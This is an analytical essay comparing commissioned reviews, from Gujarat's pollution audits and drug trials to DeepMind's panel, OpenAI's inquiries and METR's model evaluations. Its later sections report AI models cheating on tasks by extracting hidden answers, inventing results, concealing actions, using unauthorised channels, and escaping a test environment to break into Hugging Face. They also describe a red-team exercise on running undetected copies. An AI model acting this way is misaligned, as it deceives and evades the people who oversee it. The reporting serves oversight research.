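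The court's scheme had safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But the plant still picked the auditor and paid for the audit. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that kept the old system during the trial paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

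An auditor in this market gained by reporting low pollution readings. A high reading could lead the regulator to fine or close the plant, so the plant would look for a different auditor the next year. A low reading carried little risk for the auditor, because the regulator thought the audits were unreliable and gave them only a cursory look. If the plant and the auditor agreed on the result beforehand, the auditor could also skip the laboratory work and charge less than auditors who did it.

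### The new system

The economists worked with the regulator on plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years starting in 2009, 233 plants were audited under new rules, while 240 stayed under the old ones.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants, and the plants had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditors from a central pool raised for the study. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor found, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and sampled the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew their readings might be checked, but in the first year they did not know what would happen if they were wrong.

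In the second year, the researchers began paying auditors for accuracy. They ranked auditors by how much their readings differed from the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of that year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of the plants under the old system. These did not affect anyone's pay, and the researchers did not pass them to the regulator. The measurements showed how accurate the auditors were when the plants hired them.

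### What the second measurements showed

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a chimney, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the colleges found 19% in that range.

The colleges did not find the cluster of readings just under the limit that the auditors reported, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor who never took a sample could not have known that a plant was very clean, and a figure slightly under the limit was a safe guess.

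Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings met the standard. The auditors wrongly reported a further 29% as compliant. On average, the auditors' readings were 0.30 standard deviations too low, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary among plants.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80% and closed nearly 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still put 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement is unlikely to have come from better firms joining the new system.

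Plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit, readings at plants under the new rules averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations.

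The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that slightly exceeded the limit, but it closed or threatened to close most plants found emitting more than ten times the limit. Truthful audits changed plants' behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The economists tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, though these figures rest on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution.

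About 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in the first year, although the law required one. Assigning an auditor did not make plants more likely to submit an audit.

### Four changes at once

The trial introduced random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee and the second measurements together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. It shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from payment, selection or checking. It therefore does not prove that auditors should not take money from the organisations they audit, though people often cite it for that.

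When pay for accuracy started, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the bonus was not randomised, and something else could have changed that January. There is weaker evidence that auditors whose work had recently been re-measured became more accurate at the plants that had hired them.

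The economists also had theoretical reasons to expect the parts to work best together. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe an auditor whom someone else chose. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor with a lenient reputation will keep winning business even if a checker occasionally exposes its false readings. And an auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

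Gujarat later adopted only some of the reforms, which could have helped show how much each part mattered, but nobody designed the rollout as a test. The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 and, after the High Court agreed, introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. They postponed the on-site re-measurement, which would have shown whether the other changes were working. In 2019, 3ie found that officials were still reading the audit reports themselves, without sending anyone to check. One former official said that the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions.

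The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's state auditor, later examined 26 of these audit reports from 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, found that the auditors' figures did not match the regulator's own inspection data. The CAG concluded that the purpose of the scheme was "defeated", mainly because the public could not see the reports and they lacked data on the total pollution each plant emitted. These findings do not prove that dishonest reporting had returned, because honest readings taken on different days can differ, and the 26 plants included refineries and power stations, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the trial.

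India introduced national rules for environmental auditors in 2025. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that the rules bar auditors from having financial ties to the plants they audit, but leave fees to later government guidelines and still let plants hire auditors themselves. The Indian magazine Down To Earth reports in *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* that the rules assign projects to auditors at random. Both could be right if random assignment covers only the audits that the authorities order.

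### Shopping among honest auditors

Many of Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, but a company can also get a misleading result by choosing among honest auditors. Suppose a plant exceeds the pollution limit on most days but can meet it for an afternoon by running its filters at full power. Nine auditors insist on arriving unannounced, and a tenth makes appointments. All ten report accurate readings. If plants can choose, most of those that exceed the limit will hire the tenth, and the regulator will receive accurate readings that understate how much the plants usually pollute. The other nine will lose clients until they start making appointments too.

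Nobody in this example has to ask for a favour, and the tenth auditor may sincerely believe that appointments are more efficient. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, so even an auditor who tries to be neutral may settle close calls in the client's favour.

If one auditor in ten were lenient, random assignment would send only about a tenth of the plants to that auditor. It would not help if all ten arranged their visits in advance, as auditors under both systems did in the trial.

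AI evaluators differ in what they can test as well as in how strict they are. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks and possible remedies, warns that a system may pass an audit because the auditor lacks the knowledge or capacity to test it properly. A developer worried about its model's hacking skills could hire an excellent evaluator of biological risks and truthfully announce that outside experts had found no serious problem. The catalogue recommends pre-release access for auditors the developer did not choose.

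### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence on payment than auditing does. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and researchers have compared those trials with others for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that made such comparisons. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

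Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies. There was too little evidence on side effects to tell whether sponsored studies differed from others.

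The reviewers then asked whether sponsored studies were of lower quality. They used standard checks from medical research, such as whether a trial assigned patients at random and whether it kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the drug. They found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of these checks, and sponsored studies did better at concealing who was getting the drug. The reviewers concluded that the standard measures of quality could not explain the bias.

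A sponsor can influence a trial before any of these checks apply. The ways to do so include framing the question, designing the trial, analyzing the data and wording the conclusions, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). For example, a company can compare its drug with a low dose of a competitor's in an otherwise flawless trial. Sponsors are also closely involved in the work. *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Academic authors entered the data without help from the sponsor or its contractor in only one of them.

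This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's in one respect, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. Companies may fund trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which would produce more favourable results even without bias. That could explain part of the difference in results, but not why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often.

### Measuring an AI model twice

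The Gujarat trial depended on second measurements, which exposed false readings, gave auditors a reason to stop reporting them, and were used to set the auditors' bonuses. Chimney emissions are well suited to this kind of check because the reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team with the same equipment should get a similar number a week later. Sampling and laboratory charges for a full year's audit of a plant came to only about 20,000 rupees, or $400.

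A judgement that an AI model is safe to release is harder to check than a pollution reading. It is partly a forecast of what people will do with the model, and there is often no agreed limit to compare it with. If a second evaluator finds a dangerous ability that the first one missed, the first may have been dishonest, or may have had less time or less skill at drawing the ability out. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be difficult because the more alarming answer is not always the right one. Repeating the work is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of even the most basic AI audit at $300,000 or more.

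The AI market also differs from Gujarat's, which had several hundred plants and 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. There are few AI developers and their evaluators are highly specialised, so a random draw could send a biologist to test a model's hacking skills. Duflo and colleagues suggested that assignments should last more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes. Nearly all had specific standards, and all gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Outsiders examining AI often lacked such access.

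These differences weaken the case for copying central assignment, as some proposals for AI would, but they don't remove it. Someone other than the developer could still choose the evaluator, and the drug trials suggest that the same person should help choose the question. A second team can also check parts of an evaluation with little effort. If the developer keeps the model version and the evaluator keeps its logs, the second team can rerun a sample of the automated tests and confirm that the first team ran them. Some of Gujarat's auditors apparently did not run the tests on their chimney samples.

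## A panel, a law-firm inquiry and a commission at AI developers, 2016–2025

AI developers asked outsiders to examine their conduct before outside testing of their models became routine. In an early case, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health unit in February 2016 and announced a panel of nine Independent Reviewers to scrutinise it. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses when blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage. To test the app, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients in late 2015 without telling the patients. New Scientist magazine criticised the arrangement in April 2016, and the link to Google alarmed many people.

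Accounts differ on whether the panel came before or after this criticism. DeepMind (2017) said it had invited the reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". Research Professional News described the panel as a response to concerns about the Royal Free project, and the Science Media Centre dated the invitations to June 2016, two months after the New Scientist article. DeepMind may have promised a panel in February and recruited its members later, but in that case it overstated how early it had invited them.

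### Nine reviewers at DeepMind Health

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, personally appointed all nine reviewers. He had not worked with any of them, and wrote that he wanted people with a reputation for integrity who would "yell at us". The reviewers included the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet* Richard Horton, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the others elected as chair. The panel called this selection process ad hoc and asked the public for better ideas.

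In most other respects the reviewers had better terms than the World Bank first gave Salim. They had their own secretariat and set their own agenda, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). They signed a short pledge but no non-disclosure agreement, and could talk to the press freely. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on any expert without its approval, and required only that they publish an annual report. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind paid the difference at their request. That total was less than a tenth of the cost of the Morse review and trivial for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

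The panel used the money to hire experts in areas its members did not know. It asked three security companies for quotes and chose one, whose analysts spent two weeks examining DeepMind's data centre and software. They found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The panel also asked Britain's medical royal colleges to suggest specialists who could judge whether the unit's projects would help patients. DeepMind paid for this work but did not choose who did it, much as the factories in the Gujarat experiment did not choose their auditors.

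The most important question was whether DeepMind should have had the 1.6 million records. The panel hired Peter Wainman, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, made clear that it did not want a defence of DeepMind, and arranged for him to see the unredacted contracts. He advised that the Royal Free was the data controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, and that DeepMind was only a processor acting for it. Any legal fault in the transfer therefore lay with the hospital. The panel did not comment further because its role did not include reviewing the hospital.

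The legal advice was probably sound, since Britain's data protection regulator took the same view of DeepMind's role when it ruled against the Royal Free in the same week of July 2017. But Wainman's opinion dealt with DeepMind's legal duties, and the panel had promised to hold the company to a higher standard than the law. The panel's main complaint about the original agreement was that it lacked clarity. DeepMind criticised itself more harshly, admitting that it had underestimated the public's likely fears and the complexity of the rules on patient data. It added, "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

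medConfidential, which campaigns on the privacy of medical records, thought the panel had let the company off. The reviewers had called for a way to test software without exposing patients' records. The campaigners replied that such methods already existed, including one from the supplier of the Royal Free's own records system, and that DeepMind simply hadn't used them. They compared the report to a child's alibi: "Ask my mum". In Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data*, the complaint was that the reviewers seemed unsure how the company applied AI to health records, despite their special access. That is a fair criticism of a panel that commissioned work on law, security, ergonomics and patient involvement but no separate study of the machine learning. It matters less for Streams, which did not use AI at the time.

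Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should copy the terms.

### A panel that could not outlive its unit

Because the panel was permanent, it could check whether DeepMind had followed its advice, which Morse and Salim had no standing to do. The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that DeepMind had dealt with the security weaknesses, published further hospital contracts and greatly improved its work with patients. The reviewers still objected that DeepMind paid its patient advisers in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which they thought disadvantaged the poorest. They also wrote 12 principles, on subjects such as privacy and reasonable profit, and DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year.

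The reviewers' most serious question was whether Alphabet or a new chief executive could reverse the several ways in which DeepMind had gone beyond what the law required. They recommended that the unit look for ways to make its public commitments reliable even if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise.

The panel's own terms also changed in 2018. The reviewers had worked unpaid as a sign of independence, but this left some of them out of pocket, and some struggled to find enough time for the work. In 2017 they had suggested that DeepMind pay them, provided that appointments became more independent. In 2018 DeepMind began paying each of them £6,157 a year. The chair and a DeepMind representative would now nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say. Fees for nine reviewers came to about £55,000 a year, more than the panel's original budget for secretariat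 and experts. The reviewers also agreed to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything other than the annual report, which gave the company time to prepare a reply but did not let it change the text.

Dominic King, a former surgeon who led DeepMind Health's work on Streams, welcomed the reviewers' "robust challenges" in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google under King's leadership, without mentioning the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form, because a body focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international business. Three new reviewers had been due to join the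 panel that summer.

There is no evidence that DeepMind closed the panel because of anything the panel had written, and the stated reason is plausible. The hospitals kept legal control over their patients' records, and the regulator expected its own measures to stay in place. But the panel closed just as a new owner was taking over the promises, which was the moment the reviewers had worried about. The reviewers could have compared what Google did next with the 12 principles, and nobody else had agreed to do so.

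Every standing panel faces this risk. The World Commission on Dams planned to close when it published its report, so funders could not threaten it with closure. A permanent panel continues only while its commissioner wants it to, so members who value their work have a reason to avoid a fight that might end it. DeepMind's reviewers showed little sign of holding back, since their second report was tougher on the company's business model than their first. To guard against a sudden closure, they would have needed a contract that bound any new owner, for example to keep the panel for a fixed period or to pay for a final report. The three-year terms they proposed in 2017 would not have been enough, because fixed terms for members would not have kept the panel open.

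### WilmerHale and its client

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats under the settlement. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

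The new board set up a special committee, led by Taylor and Summers, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December to investigate the dismissal. Neither man had taken part in the events, which made them better overseers than people who had. But both owed their seats to the settlement that had brought Altman back, and they had just seen what happened to the company when a board dismissed him. It would have been very hard for them to act on a finding that he had to go.

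The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the statement OpenAI issued when the inquiry ended on 8 March 2024. That was a lot of evidence to review in three months, and much of it would have been unavailable to a reviewer without the company's cooperation. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

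The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It said that the old board acted in good faith and within its discretion, but did not foresee how much its decision would destabilise the company. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) adds that the old board was also faulted for not letting Altman respond before dismissing him. His conduct "did not mandate removal". The board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his board seat.

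News reports conflated these statements. Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), is typical. But a finding that directors did not have to dismiss someone is much weaker than a finding that he did nothing wrong. A reader cannot tell from the summary whether the lawyers thought Altman had been honest with the board or had misled it in ways that did not force it to act. The special committee, not the law firm, recommended expressing confidence in him.

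The details mattered because the old board's complaint was about honesty. For example, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to the GPT-4 model, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. This account is consistent with the summary, since the board objected to being misled, even if the matter concerned safety. But people outside OpenAI who read that the dismissal had nothing to do with product safety would probably not have guessed that such an episode had occurred. After the inquiry, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable.

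OpenAI's announcement gave no reason for withholding the report, but one likely reason is legal. In the United States, a client can usually keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. If it publishes the lawyers' report, it may lose that protection for the interviews and notes behind it. OpenAI's lawyers had reason to be careful, because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had sued the company the week before. Despite this risk, the independent directors of Wells Fargo published a report of more than 100 pages by their own law firm in 2017 on the bank's fake-accounts scandal.

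A law firm in this position, however scrupulous its lawyers, lacks the independence that Morse and Berger had, because it works for a client that sets the question and controls the findings. When World Bank managers misrepresented the Morse report, Morse and Berger wrote to every executive director to correct them. If OpenAI's summary had left out something important, WilmerHale's duty of confidentiality would normally have stopped it from saying so in public. The US Supreme Court drew a similar contrast in the 1984 opinion that the SEC quoted on auditors, describing a lawyer as the client's confidential adviser and advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies a company's accounts also owes a duty to the investing public.

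Witnesses may speak more freely to a lawyer who can keep their statements confidential, and directors need frank advice before deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. A law-firm inquiry may therefore have informed OpenAI's board well, but it was a poor way to reassure people outside the company, who had to trust that Taylor and Summers had summarised it fairly.

### The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission

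OpenAI's next review concerned the charity that controlled it. OpenAI had begun in 2015 as a non-profit and later added a for-profit company, and it now wanted to restructure to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to approve, because they oversee charities' assets. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian non-profits, wanted the attorneys general to make the company transfer its charitable assets to an independent body, as had happened with the health insurer Blue Cross of California.

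In April 2025 OpenAI convened a commission to advise on the non-profit's future. Its convener was Daniel Zingale, who had advised three governors of California. The four advisers were the farm workers' leader Dolores Huerta, the foundation heads Monica Lozano and Robert Ross, and Jack Oliver, a political and financial adviser. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* reports that they had 90 days and were to concentrate on California. OpenAI chose the members without giving the coalition the kind of say that campaigners had won in choosing the dams commission. Neither the commission, in its published report, nor OpenAI's board, in its reply, said whether the members were paid or by whom.

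The commission's timetable suited OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, reported that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, had promised the board would use the advice "well before the end of 2025", the date by which OpenAI needed to have restructured. On 15 May, two months before the commission reported, OpenAI (2025) cited it in a letter to California's attorney general that accused Musk of harassment and misinformation. The company described its commissioners as respected leaders who would learn from civic leaders "who share its vision". It could therefore present them as evidence of good faith before they had given it any advice.

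The main limit on the commission was its remit, which was to gather views on how OpenAI's philanthropy could address "long-term systemic issues". The remit did not include the two questions dividing OpenAI from its critics, which were whether the non-profit should keep legal control of the company and how large a share it should own. One former employee who had joined a court brief against the restructuring objected that the commission did nothing to answer the question of control.

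A narrow remit can limit a review even when the commissioner does not interfere. Reviewers with ample money, their own staff and full freedom to publish may still say nothing about the matter in dispute because they were not asked to examine it. The public may then mistake their approval of one part for approval of the whole. Reviewers can push against such limits, as the Morse panel did when it looked into hydrology, but this takes time and evidence. The Nonprofit Commission had 90 days, and as late as July OpenAI had not said how many shares the non-profit would hold.

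### What the commissioners said about their independence

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) reported in July that it had heard from more than 500 people and 100 organisations, partly through seven listening sessions. Its members wrote that they had initiated every engagement on their own terms and that OpenAI had given them "unfettered access" to its most senior researchers. Zingale told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that the commission had decided early not to deal with Altman at all, to protect its independence.

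That decision avoided one source of pressure, but it also meant that the commissioners could not question the person with the most influence over the restructuring. The researchers they met could explain the technology and their own motives. The commissioners came away trusting that OpenAI's commitment to its mission "runs deep", but researchers' sincerity is weak evidence of what a company will do with a charity's assets.

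Calvin Kia Abbasi was the commission's principal writer, and Serena Kirk handled its community outreach. The commission did not say who employed them. Who employed the staff caused much trouble in Salim's review, where the Bank had lent him the secretariat. There is no sign of similar interference here, but readers cannot rule it out.

Many of the groups consulted also had an interest in the outcome, because the commission wanted OpenAI's non-profit to spend heavily on community organisations, unions, the arts and public understanding of AI, and they could expect to apply for that money. They included the Dolores Huerta Foundation and Lozano's College Futures Foundation. The commissioners may well have been right that such groups needed support, but people who hope for a grant have a reason to soften their criticism of the donor. The commission also heard from critics, including the San Francisco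 Foundation and LatinoProsperity, and acknowledged that some communities distrusted its process.

The commission also went somewhat beyond its brief. It advised that the non-profit's directors put the public mission first, that the for-profit business guarantee the non-profit's funding, and that any transferred assets be valued fairly. It called oversight by the attorneys general a strength. But it proposed no figure for the stake and no limit on how many directors could sit on both boards. Its main message, that a non-profit should stay in control, was less of a challenge than it appeared, since OpenAI had announced in May that one would. More specific proposals included an emergency fund for community groups, a rule that humans must lead the non-profit, and an independently written report card on AI companies a year later. The commission did not say who should write or pay for the report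 card.

The commission's recommendations did not bind OpenAI. In a reply published with the report, OpenAI's board thanked the commission, called its findings independent and described the contributions of the people it had consulted as "valuable input", but did not commit to any particular recommendation. Soon afterwards, the company announced a $50 million fund for non-profits and community organisations, which was close to one of the commission's requests. The fund was small compared with the stake under negotiation.

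The attorneys general allowed the restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake worth about $130 billion. All but one of its directors also sit on the company's board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the commission's call for insulation from the for-profit business, but it breaks no specific rule the commission proposed. Critics quoted by KPBS (2025) also wanted more independence for the foundation's safety committee, which would later receive evaluators' reports. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest".

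Her organisation and LatinoProsperity had both taken part in the listening process. LatinoProsperity's chief executive, Orson Aguilar, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Another participant, the advocacy group Encode, received a subpoena from OpenAI during the litigation over the restructuring. Being consulted did not make these groups more inclined to trust the outcome, perhaps because the questions they cared about most were left to OpenAI and the attorneys general.

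## METR's reviews under non-disclosure agreements, 2025–2026

A common reason to distrust a commissioned review is that the developer paid for it. This objection applies less to METR than to most reviewers, because METR declines payment from the developers it assesses and relies on donors instead. Its work in 2025 and 2026 shows which of a developer's other controls over a review still matter when there is no fee.

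According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers payment to all its outside assessors, so it would have paid METR. The payment never depends on the results, and OpenAI accepts that some assessors will refuse it. Assessors must also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidential information and factual errors. The check for factual errors leaves the company more discretion, since it may sincerely think that a conclusion it dislikes is wrong.

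OpenAI attached extracts from its contracts to this post. They require assessors to get written approval before publishing. Confidential information includes OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and work the assessor creates with them. The contract terms are also confidential. Most of these restrictions expire after two years, except those on trade secrets, and one extract allows assessors to publish results from the publicly released version of a model.

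OpenAI therefore has the most control before a release, when an unwelcome finding could still change its decision to release the model. If it never releases a model, an assessor may have to wait two years or get permission before disclosing its findings. This situation arose in August 2026, when METR investigated the behavior of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to sell.

### Checking the tests of gpt-oss

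In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it and train it further. OpenAI could not recall the model once it was released, so it first tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Its staff trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested them. METR reviewed their methods and published its account in October.

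OpenAI asked for a review rather than a separate set of tests because few organisations outside the large developers could run experiments of this size. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by those developers, describes the strengths and limits of such methodology reviews in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Reviewers can tell whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, but they cannot catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs it.

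OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it concerned the tests and OpenAI's staff could carry it out within 14 business days using data they could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it.

The review still changed OpenAI's work. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI added training data about biology protocols containing deliberate errors and reran its models on a corrected version of an important biology test. METR had also asked how often the model refused requests before and after the extra training. OpenAI published graphs for a version trained only not to refuse and described how it had trained it. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations.

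OpenAI reported adopting nine recommendations, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference is probably the urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly met. It asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's own rules call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share or explain them. Without them, METR could help improve the tests but could not tell whether the results met the threshold for High.

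METR originally supported this criticism by describing differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the passage because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR did so, disclosed the removal in a footnote, and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. The edit was small, but it removed evidence on the subject where METR was least satisfied. In its own account a month later, OpenAI wrote that it had addressed gaps reviewers pointed out, but it did not mention the thresholds.

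### GPT-5.6 Sol

Under a similar agreement, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a much more capable model, in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version and one without the usual restrictions, along with the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the resulting post.

METR set out to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

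Although its own measurement had failed, METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety rules. The conclusion may well have been right, but METR based it partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under review.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential material, and it wrote that the check had not changed its conclusions or tone. But it warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, so nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". METR still preferred trying such evaluations to waiting for a formal oversight system, which it thought would add friction.

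A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which asked evaluators to report what claim they were testing, how they had set up the model, how much computing they had used, and how they had checked for cheating and faulty tasks. This is good technical advice, and METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show why it is needed. The playbook did not ask evaluators to disclose who had paid them or who had approved the text, which readers also need to know.

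METR also took some reassurance from the fact that OpenAI had detected incidents in which the model cheated or concealed what it was doing, and had told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that the company would notice more serious problems. Events in the following weeks weakened this argument. OpenAI later disclosed that agents in its training runs had been using unauthorised message boards since May. In July, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour in the Hugging Face case and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Whether or not it was paid, METR could reason only from incidents that OpenAI had noticed and shared, and these could not show how many OpenAI had missed.

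### Anthropic's risk reports and a report on four companies

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In 2025, METR reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work inside the company. It agreed that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the argument. It later reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6.

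The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of work a holistic review, in which the reviewer follows the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and looks for weak steps. Such a review can reveal that a company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the company assembles the documents, which may describe how its safeguards should work rather than how they perform when something goes wrong.

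METR had more control over its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, because it wrote the report itself and covered four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their internal models, read the models' chains of thought and see non-public evidence. METR assessed whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. The report listed 44 incidents in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by inventing results or concealing what they had done.

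As part of this work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. His task was to imagine he was a malicious version of Claude and work out how to run copies of himself without the company noticing, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

METR first gave each of the four companies a private report, and each company then approved which of its non-public evidence METR could publish. No single company could decide the contents of the whole report, and METR would still have had material from the other three if one had refused. Comparing several companies also made it harder to dismiss the incidents as the fault of one careless developer. The weakness of a voluntary report is that developers can decline to take part, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline.

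### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Other AI executives demanded more detail. OpenAI promised that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a thorough review with outside advisers, according to Fortune (2026). A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders instead asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*.

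OpenAI was under pressure when it chose METR and needed a reviewer whom critics respected, as the World Bank did when it appointed Morse. But Morse's panel had seven months from the outset, while METR's agreement provided for two days.

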